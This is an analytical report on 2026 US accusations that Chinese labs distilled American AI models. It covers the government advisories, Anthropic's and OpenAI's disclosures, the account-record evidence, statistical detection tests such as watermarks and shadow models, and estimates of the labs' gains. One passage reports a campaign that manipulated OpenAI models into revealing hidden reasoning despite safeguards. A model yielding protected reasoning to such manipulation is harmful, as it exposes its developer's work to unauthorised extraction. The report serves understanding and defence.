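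Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a critical Chinese account, reports that Kratsios wanted the government and companies to share information, develop common defences and look for ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. He accepted, however, that legitimate distillation is essential to the industry. It says that after the memo, the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the matter with other governments.

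OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. Sharing helps the companies recognise a distiller that moves between services, but it also makes their accusations less independent. If Anthropic gives a list of suspicious accounts to OpenAI and the government, and all three later accuse the same lab, outsiders can't tell whether each has its own evidence or all are relying on Anthropic's list.

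The accusations became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop the model. *美国警告制裁中国AI公司* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the German broadcaster DW, covers the accusation and the responses to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and restrictions on access to American technology. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance and credited original improvements to its architecture. Both Kratsios's claim and Moonshot's could be true, since a model with an original architecture can still be trained on a rival's text.

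Some researchers weren't convinced by Kratsios either, and told the *South China Morning Post* that the claim lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). American companies were also divided. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection.

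### The September disclosures

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called the companies' conduct "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *What is AI distillation?*).

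Caixin Global's summary of the advisory, labelled as AI-generated, lists the main allegations against each company. DeepSeek allegedly used American models to generate training data for R1, an allegation that contradicts what the company told *Nature*'s referees. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Alibaba allegedly distilled several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen. The agencies also called distillation "the core" of these companies' development strategy, which a count of exchanges could not establish.

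Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, described campaigns by seven labs and gave figures for five of them. For the daily averages below, "May to July" is assumed to mean all 92 days.

| Lab | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
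| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Alibaba's total is far above the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, although the two periods overlap. Even if every exchange in the June count took place in May or June, 122 million of the later total would not have been in that count. Either the campaign grew greatly after the letter or Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba.

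Much of the alleged activity was hard distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning, then converted the results into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, so that people who thought they were using Kimi or a DeepSeek model received Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, both companies kept exchanges for training, and Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

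The other alleged uses cover most of the jobs involved in smart distillation. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude judge its models' outputs, score and filter training data, and write tasks and tests. In one part of Zhipu's campaign, most of the exchanges were for cleaning up reasoning it had already collected. Xiaomi also allegedly used Claude as a judge, Alibaba used it to help develop its training software, and SenseTime had it write code for a distillation pipeline and monitor training runs. Anthropic counted all of this as illicit distillation and didn't divide its totals by use, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 151 million exchanges supplied text for a student model to copy.

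Anthropic and the government agencies both named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, but only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. Their accounts differ more seriously on Fable 5. Anthropic says the campaigns it attributed targeted its Opus models and that only one distillation case involved Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu, which it says gave up because of the model's safeguards. This doesn't refute the government's claim that Moonshot copied Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, since the agencies may have had other information or counted access through other companies' services. But the most detailed public evidence against Moonshot concerns a different Claude model.

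China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as "groundless and legally unsound", in the translation used by EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) quotes the same reply in Chinese. The ministry's denial is general and doesn't address particular accounts or periods.

### OpenAI accuses Moonshot

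On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It first noticed a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by the time it shut the operation down on 28 July. Johnson (2026) reports these figures in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, an article for the security news site CyberScoop. OpenAI said the operators had manipulated the models into revealing their reasoning, and that nobody had broken its encryption or gained access to stored conversations.

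OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but it wasn't sure that all the activity was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information for security reasons. This is reasonable, because other distillers could learn what to hide from a published list of clues, but it means readers can't check the attribution themselves.

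OpenAI's announcement, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning "to help train, reproduce, or improve another model". Like Anthropic's, this definition includes grades and exam questions that the model produces.

### The counter-claim and Musk's testimony

On 27 July, the Chinese commerce ministry said many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models in their research and training, and it accused the United States of double standards. The statement, as DW reported it, named no company and gave no figures.

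There is plenty of public evidence that Americans learn from Chinese models. For example, the OpenThoughts researchers used QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 as teachers. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor promoted its new Composer 2 model without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the service's responses, and a Cursor co-founder then confirmed the connection. Another Cursor employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2.

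But Cursor started from Kimi's parameters, which Moonshot had released for others to use, and trained them further, which isn't distillation. The OpenThoughts researchers did distil, but from models whose developers permit it. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it is done within a company or from an open model with a permissive licence. So the ministry is probably right that American developers distil Chinese models, but it hasn't shown that they do so without permission.

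Elon Musk's testimony, mentioned earlier, that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models is better evidence of a double standard. Mahmood lists xAI among the American companies that have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models. Musk was under oath and had no obvious reason to invent an admission against his own company. An executive can also know how his company used the outputs, which OpenAI's records can't directly show. But Musk didn't establish how much xAI took or how much it mattered, and his remark that AI companies generally do the same isn't proof against any particular one.

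### What account records can show

All the detailed accusations rely on account records, which show who sent requests to a model and what they asked. In February Anthropic said it had linked accounts to labs through internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers, and matched information in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff there.

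The evidence against MiniMax included timing. Anthropic compared the traffic with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business might also switch quickly to a better model, but the switch is stronger evidence when combined with the other evidence, because thousands of supposedly separate customers are unlikely to make the same decision on the same day.

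A lab has to use its records to link accounts, because one account may look innocent on its own. The suspicious prompts that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July averaged four per user. Anthropic says Moonshot's forwarded requests went through a network of 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 requests per account over ten days, no more than a moderately busy person might send. Alibaba's traffic was easier to notice because, at its peak, just over 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 each.

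Linking accounts to each other doesn't always identify the lab behind them, because many distillers buy access from resellers who also serve other customers. Anthropic found that some accounts it associated with Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributes all of a shared account's traffic to the first lab it identifies will overstate that lab's total. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions but doesn't publish an error rate.

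Records also do not directly show what a lab did with the answers. AI developers query rival models for reasons other than training, most often to compare them with their own. A lab that ran Claude through 15 tests of 1,000 questions each, with ten attempts per question, would generate 150,000 exchanges. DeepSeek's total in February was no larger than a thorough evaluation would need, so Anthropic's case against it depends on the content of the requests. Asking Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer does little to measure how good Claude is. Volume is much stronger evidence against Alibaba, because no plausible evaluation needs 151 million exchanges.

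Sometimes the records also contain evidence about training. When a lab has Claude write its training software, Anthropic can see part of the process that would otherwise be hidden on the lab's computers. SenseTime, for example, allegedly used Claude to launch and monitor training runs. Such evidence may be how Anthropic can say which Qwen versions learned from Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't explain the basis for that claim.

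A company that buys logs of conversations with a rival's model may not appear in the rival's account records. SenseTime allegedly bought such logs from data vendors, which had got them from services that customers used to reach Claude. Anthropic's records would show those customers' requests, but nothing connecting them to SenseTime. In such cases investigators need a leak, an admission or some trace in the finished model.

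### Testing the finished model

Investigators can test a finished model for evidence of what it learned. These tests are easier to run on most of the accused Chinese labs' models than on Grok or GPT, because most of those labs' models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their output probabilities. The tests also don't depend on the accuser's private records, so a neutral laboratory could repeat them. Anthropic's two disclosures don't describe any such test.

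It is hard to say how much resemblance between two models suggests copying. Models from unrelated companies already make many of the same mistakes and use many of the same metaphors, and a model can pick up a rival's habits from public web pages. Relying on a simple similarity score would therefore lead to many false accusations.

#### Shadow models

A shadow-model test measures this ordinary resemblance by experiment. The investigator trains stand-ins for the suspect, called shadow models, without any of the alleged teacher's outputs. Each stand-in gets a similarity score, for instance the probability it gives to the teacher's answers to unusual questions. If $m$ shadow models are tested and $b$ of them score at least as high as the suspect, the result is

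$$\text{p-value} = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

which is roughly the chance that an innocent model of the same type would look this suspicious. With 49 shadow models, all scoring below the suspect, the p-value is 1/50, or 0.02.

In a small 2026 study, a shadow-model test identified all the distilled suspect models at a significance level of 0.02, meaning it should wrongly flag no more than 2% of non-distilled models. That is impressive, but results from small samples can be partly due to luck. If a test detects ten out of ten distilled models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because a test with that rate would detect ten in a row about 5% of the time.

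A 2% false-alarm rate is also less reassuring when investigators test many models. Suppose they test 100 models, ten of which are distilled, and catch all ten. On average, they will also wrongly flag 1.8 of the other 90, so about 15% of the flagged models were not distilled. If only one of the 100 is distilled and they catch it, that share rises to about two-thirds. The test is therefore more useful for checking a lab already implicated by account records than for searching the whole industry.

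Even the 2% figure holds only if the shadow models resemble the suspect in everything except distillation. Nobody is likely to train 49 separate trillion-parameter models to investigate Kimi K3. Smaller models may resemble Claude less simply because they are worse, which would make a frontier model stand out even if it had not been distilled from Claude. The shadow models must also have seen a similar amount of chatbot text from the web. Otherwise, the accidental exposure that DeepSeek described could look like deliberate copying.

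#### Reference models

A cheaper test compares the suspect with one existing reference model that presumably didn't learn from the teacher, such as an earlier version from the same developer. For $n$ tokens written by the alleged teacher, the average difference is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(y_j \mid s, y_{<j}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid s, y_{<j})\Big]$$

where $p$ is the suspect's probability for each token and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's. A positive value means that the suspect finds the teacher's text more predictable than the reference model does.

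Suppose the suspect model typically gives Claude's tokens a probability of 50% and the reference model gives them 40%, so $R$ is about 0.223. To check whether this is evidence of copying, the investigator runs the same comparison on text from an unrelated model and gets 45% and 37%, or an $R$ of about 0.196. Most of the first result therefore came from the suspect model being better at predicting text in general, and only about 0.027 is specific to Claude.

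Whether 0.03 is suspicious depends on how much this figure varies between models that weren't trained on Claude's outputs, and one reference model isn't enough to measure that. A reference-based test needs a collection of such models to set its false-alarm rate, much as a shadow-model test does. They are getting harder to find as more developers train on each other's outputs. If the reference model had itself learned from Claude, a suspect that had copied Claude would look as if it hadn't.

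#### Watermarks

A watermark lets a provider calculate the false-alarm rate without testing models known not to have been trained on its outputs. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each position, depending on the tokens just before it. The provider's software makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers won't notice, but a student model trained on enough of the text also becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens.

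If half the vocabulary is green, an innocent model should choose green tokens about half the time, since it has no access to the key. For $n$ tokens, of which $g$ are green, the provider computes

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance predicts. If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, $z$ is 4, which would happen by chance about three times in 100,000. If 52% of only 1,000 tokens are green, $z$ is 1.3, which would happen about once in ten.

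In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect that open-weight student models had been trained on watermarked text, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. The calculation assumes that tokens are independent, so the tester must count repeated phrases only once. Otherwise, a common phrase that happens to contain tokens the watermark favours could produce a false positive.

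A watermark has to be in the text before anyone copies it, and Anthropic's disclosures don't mention one. Heavy rewriting of the text before training weakens the watermark's signal. An outside expert needs the secret key to check the result, and otherwise has to trust the provider's calculation.

A watermark shows that a student model learned from the provider's text, but not where the model's developer got it. A lab that scraped a million ChatGPT answers from public websites might test positive just like one that collected them through false accounts. To distinguish the two, a provider could use a different watermark key for each group of accounts. Traces of a suspicious group's key in the student model would link its training text to those accounts, though the text could still have reached the developer through a reseller or a public dataset.

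### Could a test reveal use as a judge?

A provider can often tell from its records that someone is using its model to grade answers, because the requests contain an answer and instructions for grading it. Anthropic could therefore describe DeepSeek's, Zhipu's and Xiaomi's use of Claude as a judge. It also reported that Zhipu had Claude grade answers from another American lab's model. That lab could tell from its own records that its model had answered the questions, but not that Claude had graded the answers.

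But legitimate customers often make the same requests. A bank checking its customer-service chatbot might send Claude thousands of the chatbot's answers with a list of points to look for. The records become incriminating only when the provider can connect the account to a competing lab.

Tests on a finished model are much less likely to reveal grading by another model than copying of that model's outputs. Watermark tests can't detect grading in reinforcement learning, because the student trains on text it wrote itself and never on the judge's words. They also can't detect questions written by an outside model, because fine-tuning normally gives the question's tokens zero weight in the training loss. A separate reward model trained on the judge's written comments could carry a watermark, but labs rarely release their reward models.

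A shadow-model or reference-based test might detect the judge's preferences instead. In the preference leakage experiments, training on a judge's choices produced about a fifth as much bias as training on its text, and the researchers knew which student had learned from which judge. An investigator without that knowledge would have to distinguish a small bias from preferences that most judges share. For example, if Claude and GPT both rate numbered lists highly, a student's frequent use of lists isn't evidence of which one graded it.

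A provider could make its grading easier to trace by planting a preference that no other judge has. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, if its model secretly gave an extra 0.1 points to answers that used one of two equally good phrases, that phrase's share would rise from 50% to 55%. A result four standard deviations from chance would then take 1,600 choices between the two phrases. Using several judges makes any one of them harder to detect. If the lab averaged the scores of three judges and only one had the planted preference, the share would rise only to 51.7%, and the same test would need about 14,400 choices. The provider would also be giving biased grades to honest customers, who use the service to get accurate ones.

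The companies therefore prohibit some uses that they can't prove from a finished model. A model trained on a rival's answers carries traces that an outsider may be able to test for, but evidence that a lab used a rival's model to grade answers comes almost entirely from the provider's own records. An independent investigation is therefore much less likely to expose a lab that does its grading through a well-hidden reseller than one that copies millions of answers.

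### When penalties deter

How good does the evidence have to be before the threat of punishment changes a lab's behaviour? In the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker set out in 1968, a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. For distillation, the penalty deters a lab if

$$G < (q - a)\,F$$

where $G$ is what the lab gains from distilling after paying for access, $F$ is the penalty, $q$ is the chance of being punished if it distils and $a$ is the chance of being punished if it doesn't. The term $a$ is there because a lab that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

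Suppose distillation would save a lab $90 million and the chance of being caught and punished is 30%. These are the penalties needed to deter it:

| Chance that an innocent lab is punished | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | Over $300 million |
| 10% | Over $450 million |
| 25% | Over $1.8 billion |

False accusations can weaken deterrence even if they don't help more guilty labs escape punishment. If Chinese labs come to believe that Washington will sanction any of them that releases a good enough model, the threat of sanctions gives them little reason to stop distilling. Public evidence would help because an innocent lab could then expect to clear itself. The secrecy around the claims about Kimi K3 gives labs less reason to expect that, whether or not the claims are true.

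By this reasoning, closing accounts is a weak penalty. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts in one network, replacements appeared within hours, so a ban costs a distiller little more than the price of new accounts. OpenAI stopped the July campaign four weeks after the first activity, and a lab can keep whatever it collected before a ban. Sanctions or the loss of American chips and software could cost a company far more, so Bessent's threat is a stronger deterrent if labs believe their conduct determines whether it is carried out.

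Providers can also reduce $G$ directly by making distillation less productive, without having to identify anyone. OpenAI reported in November that, in its internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). An attacker who needed about two attempts per success would now need about 500. Anthropic said in October that its safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, EconoTimes reports.

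These defences can also block harmless requests, though Anthropic says its classifiers could do so in fewer than 0.1% of cases. At that rate, a service that handled 100 million requests a day could still block nearly 100,000 of them by mistake. A customer can usually rephrase a blocked request, but a company wrongly placed under sanctions may lose its suppliers. Providers can therefore block a request on much weaker evidence than governments should need to punish a lab.

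## How much rival labs gain from distillation

Whether penalties deter distillation depends on how much a lab gains from it, and nobody outside the accused labs knows how much they gained. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the rapid advances of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Several researchers who follow or build such models think that copied text helps a lab get started but does little beyond that. Anthropic's counts of exchanges aren't enough to establish which view is right, but they give a rough estimate of how much text the labs could have collected.

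### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert made the first public estimate on the day of the accusation, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly for MiniMax.

That assumption is reasonable for long reasoning but probably too high for agents, which take many short steps. At each step, the software sends the whole history back to the model. Suppose a session begins with 2,000 tokens of instructions and has 20 steps, and at each step Claude writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,000. The 20 exchanges process 335,000 tokens, or nearly 17,000 each, of which Claude writes only 500. The table therefore adds a lower assumption of 1,000 tokens per exchange. The last three columns are in billions of tokens.

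| Alleged campaign against Claude | Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 | At 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 34 | 85 |
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 13 | 130 | 325 |
| DeepSeek, September report | 12.1 million | 12 | 121 | 303 |
| Moonshot, September report | 23 million | 23 | 230 | 575 |
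| Alibaba, September report | 151 million | 151 | 1,510 | 3,775 |
| All five labs, September report | 190 million | 190 | 1,900 | 4,750 |

MeriTalk quotes the American security agencies as describing "billions of tokens across millions of interactions". Taken literally, that works out to about 1,000 tokens per interaction. The phrase is too vague to rule out 10,000, but it fits the lower totals better than the trillions in the bottom rows.

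The estimates could be too high, because they include answers the labs threw away and exchanges in which Claude graded or filtered text. They could also be too low, because they leave out campaigns that Anthropic missed and any use of other companies' models.

Even the low estimates are large for fine-tuning data. The research group Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data at 6.4 billion tokens, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. OpenThoughts 3 has about 10 billion tokens, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning set has 20 billion. Lambert thinks a set ten times the size of Olmo's would be very reasonable, so MiniMax could have collected enough data to improve its fine-tuning substantially.

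Initial training, or pretraining, uses far more. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 33.6 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. People in the industry guess that the leading American labs use close to 200 trillion, according to a report on a talk by a ByteDance executive (邓 and 张, 2026, *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*). The amount Alibaba allegedly copied would be between 0.1% and 2% of that 200 trillion, or up to 11% of Microsoft AI's total. Copied text on this scale could not replace pretraining, though at the high end it would be a noticeable addition.

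CNAS overstates the gap when it says that the February total, even divided among three labs, exceeds R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". If Lambert's estimate of the total were divided equally, each lab's share would be 8 to 21 times as large as R1's data, or about one order of magnitude. The shares were also very unequal, and DeepSeek's would have been at most 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model and suspected it was a small team's experiment. That judgement doesn't apply to the July campaign, which allegedly involved 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks.

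### Why a little data can go a long way

Agentic coding, for example, is a skill that a lab can improve with relatively little text. The web is full of finished programs but has few records of someone searching a codebase, running a test that fails, misreading the error and trying again. A lab that wants its model to work this way needs such records, and it can prompt another model to produce exactly the kind it lacks.

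At 20 exchanges per session, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges come to 650,000 sessions. If it discarded four out of five, it would still have 130,000, more than the 100,000 traces that nearly doubled a student model's score on SWE-Bench Verified in Raoof and colleagues' experiment. MiniMax's model was presumably better than that student at coding to begin with, so it would have had less to gain.

Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". They can be massive when a lab has no training pipeline for a skill and a rival's model is clearly ahead, as he thought Claude Opus 4.6 was at agentic work in February. They shrink once several models have the skill, as in mathematics, where many models can now serve as teachers. In his later natolambert post, he gives the physics benchmark CritPt as a current opportunity, because American labs are far ahead on it and a first set of copied solutions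 would get a rival started.

Token counts are especially misleading when the outside model writes tasks. Suppose Claude writes 20,000 programming tasks, one per exchange, and the student attempts each of them 100 times at 10,000 tokens per attempt. The student then gets 20 billion tokens of practice from 20,000 exchanges. But if Claude also graded every attempt, one per exchange, the grading would take 2 million exchanges, more than ten times DeepSeek's total in the February report. Lambert doubts that labs can afford to use the strongest models as judges on that scale. He thinks DeepSeek probably used the grades in a small trial or to start developing its own judge.

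### The case for dependence

Anthropic makes its claim partly to defend US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Opponents of the restrictions cite good Chinese models as proof that ingenuity can make up for missing chips. Anthropic replies that these models are good partly because they learned from American ones, and that learning this way takes a fraction of the time and money of independent development. It also argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the restrictions limit copying too. All three campaigns in its February report targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths.

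This explains why a lab would want Claude's outputs, but Anthropic gives no measurement of how much any lab's model improved. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it competes with these labs and supports the controls.

CNAS describes how the gains could build on each other. Copied solutions give a model a better start in reinforcement learning, and developers can then use the improved model to write better pretraining data for its successor. Once one Chinese lab has gained a skill this way, others can learn it from that lab's model. Because computers in the United States generate the copied text, the labs can keep their scarce chips for other work.

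As evidence, CNAS points out that these companies are competent and face fierce competition, so putting so much effort into something that didn't benefit them would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and Epoch AI measurements in which distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks.

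The labs' behaviour is good evidence that distillation is worth its cost, but the cost may be low. A lab that can avoid $20 million of work by spending $2 million on Claude's answers has good reason to do so, even if its finished model is no better as a result.

According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios's April memo makes the narrower claim that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Lambert also thinks Chinese labs' approach to benchmarks makes their models look somewhat closer to the American ones than they are. If both are right, copying raises the scores people cite more than it improves the models' general ability.

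The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, tracked the gap over time in an October 2026 report. The web version, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. A later comparison scores Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

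SCSP regards distillation as a serious threat, but it also credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains and warns that "convergence does not establish causation". The timing is weak evidence that these labs depend on distillation. Most of the narrowing in the gap with American labs had happened by January 2025, and the security agencies date the extraction from "at least late 2024". The gap then widened over the next year while the alleged extraction continued. But American labs may have sped up during 2025, in which case the gap might have been wider still without distillation.

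### A cold start

Researchers who doubt that Chinese labs depend on distillation often describe it as a "cold start", a way to get a model reasoning well enough to begin reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains come afterwards, when the model is trained on problems with checkable answers. That stage uses the model's own attempts, so losing access to Claude wouldn't interrupt it.

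Millidge also thinks labs could manage without the cold start. DeepSeek showed this when it trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the results were a little odd. Labs could also have the model attempt each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts and repeat.

A large lab easily has enough compute for this, as long as the model sometimes succeeds and a program can recognise when it does. Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the lab wants 10,000 successful ones. It needs about 10 million attempts, or 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. By the rule of thumb used earlier, generating them with a model the size of MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion parameters per token, takes about $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations. That is a thousandth of what pretraining such a model on 33.6 trillion tokens takes.

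The cold start can matter a great deal for a small model, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter model that Raoof and colleagues trained. Larger models have more initial successes to build on, and MAI-Thinking-1 learned to reason without any copied traces. However, Millidge is moderately sceptical that Microsoft AI removed every reasoning trace from its web data, because such traces are now all over the internet.

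His argument applies mainly to hard distillation. He says the real bottlenecks in reinforcement learning are varied practice environments that the model can't cheat in, reliable checks on its answers, and the engineering of large training runs. But Anthropic says Chinese labs used Claude on these same problems, to write tasks, grade attempts and help develop training software. Copied reasoning might therefore only get a lab started, while this kind of help might stay useful for much longer. Nobody has published a measurement of how much it helps a large lab.

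Lambert thinks the returns from copying are falling. A typical fine-tuning set has around a million prompts, and finding good prompts is often harder than getting answers to them. After the first round of fine-tuning, a lab still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning before its model approaches Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning used to account for much more of the total improvement. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late for its outputs to have helped train either of those models, contrary to what the White House says about Kimi K3.

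The gains from copying probably don't decline steadily. Copying helps less with skills that labs already know how to train, but it becomes more useful again whenever a leading model develops a new one. A lab that is always slightly behind could keep using copied outputs to start training one new skill after another.

In February, Lambert also described outside models as a way to get more computing power. Paying for a model's answers is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and it doesn't require the money up front. On this view, distillation helps Chinese labs keep up, more by easing their chip shortage than by revealing secrets. He still wouldn't call it a crucial factor in their fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly because text from a new teacher model often makes a student model unexpectedly worse, and finding out how to use that text takes research of its own.

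### What American labs buy from people

American labs also buy worked solutions from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in mathematics, medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge calls this distilling from humans. In his account, Western labs learn from the experts, and Chinese labs learn from the Western labs and from each other.

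Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, came to a similar view in his newsletter, Interconnected. He found no Chinese equivalent of the data vendors Scale, Surge or Mercor, and one team told him it had tried local vendors and given up because the quality was poor. He sees distillation as a quick fix for this lack of data. He expects that cutting it off completely would be a temporary setback for some labs, because a data industry is easy to start once there is demand.

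CNAS draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It reasons that if Chinese labs can't buy expert data at home, they may depend on American models to supply it. Both conclusions could be right at different times, since a lab may depend on American models this year and find a substitute by next year.

Hiring experts to write 100,000 worked solutions might cost roughly $20 million, if each solution takes two hours at $100 an hour. A model that writes 25,000 tokens per solution at $25 per million tokens would produce the same number for $62,500. The difference explains why labs prefer models, as Millidge says Zyphra does too. But a company training frontier models can afford $20 million, so recruiting experts and checking their work may be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

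Later accusations weaken another part of Xu's explanation. He argued that independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they are desperate for data, while labs inside large companies can draw on their parents' products. At the time, Anthropic had publicly named only independent labs. It has since accused Alibaba of by far the largest campaign and Xiaomi of a smaller one. If Anthropic's attribution is correct, Alibaba evidently wanted Claude's outputs despite having its own data, though it may need them less than Moonshot does.

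### ByteDance goes without

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, offers a rare comparison because it says it has chosen not to distil. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told a meeting of its AI team, Seed, in July 2026 that the company wouldn't use distillation as a shortcut, even if that left it behind Chinese rivals for now, and that it should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals. Two employees described the meeting to The Information, an American technology publication, according to DoNews' *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (2026). Employees regard the policy as one reason ByteDance's language models lag, and say the internal argument about it intensifies each time a Chinese competitor releases a strong open-weight model.

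Zhu Wenjia, a manager at Seed, publicly explained the decision on 3 December. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu said distillation would be the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, and that adding a few trillion tokens of distilled data improves a model quickly. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens or more, Alibaba's alleged total would be roughly in that range.

Zhu argues that copying causes problems later. If engineers add a lot of high-quality copied data late in training, they can no longer tell whether their pretraining worked well, because the copied data hides its effects. They also don't know how the teacher's developer produced that data, so they don't learn methods they could use to improve further. Zhu also expects the data available to copy to get worse as models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text.

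The results so far are consistent with distillation helping. On one web-coding ranking, ByteDance's model came 16th, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 came second. A lack of money is unlikely to explain ByteDance's lower ranking, since the company was considering capital spending of $70 billion for 2026. Zhu acknowledged a clear gap between ByteDance and the leading American labs. ByteDance is much stronger in video, where it has more data of its own, and Xu considers that data at least as good as Google's.

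One company's example isn't enough to show how much distillation helps, however. ByteDance and Moonshot differ in their products and priorities as well as their data policies, and a company that concentrates on video may put less effort into web coding. A web-coding ranking also tests the kind of skill for which Claude's outputs are most useful, so it would exaggerate how much a lab loses overall by not using them. Employees who wanted to distil have a reason to blame the policy for the lag, and managers have a reason to present the lag as a choice.

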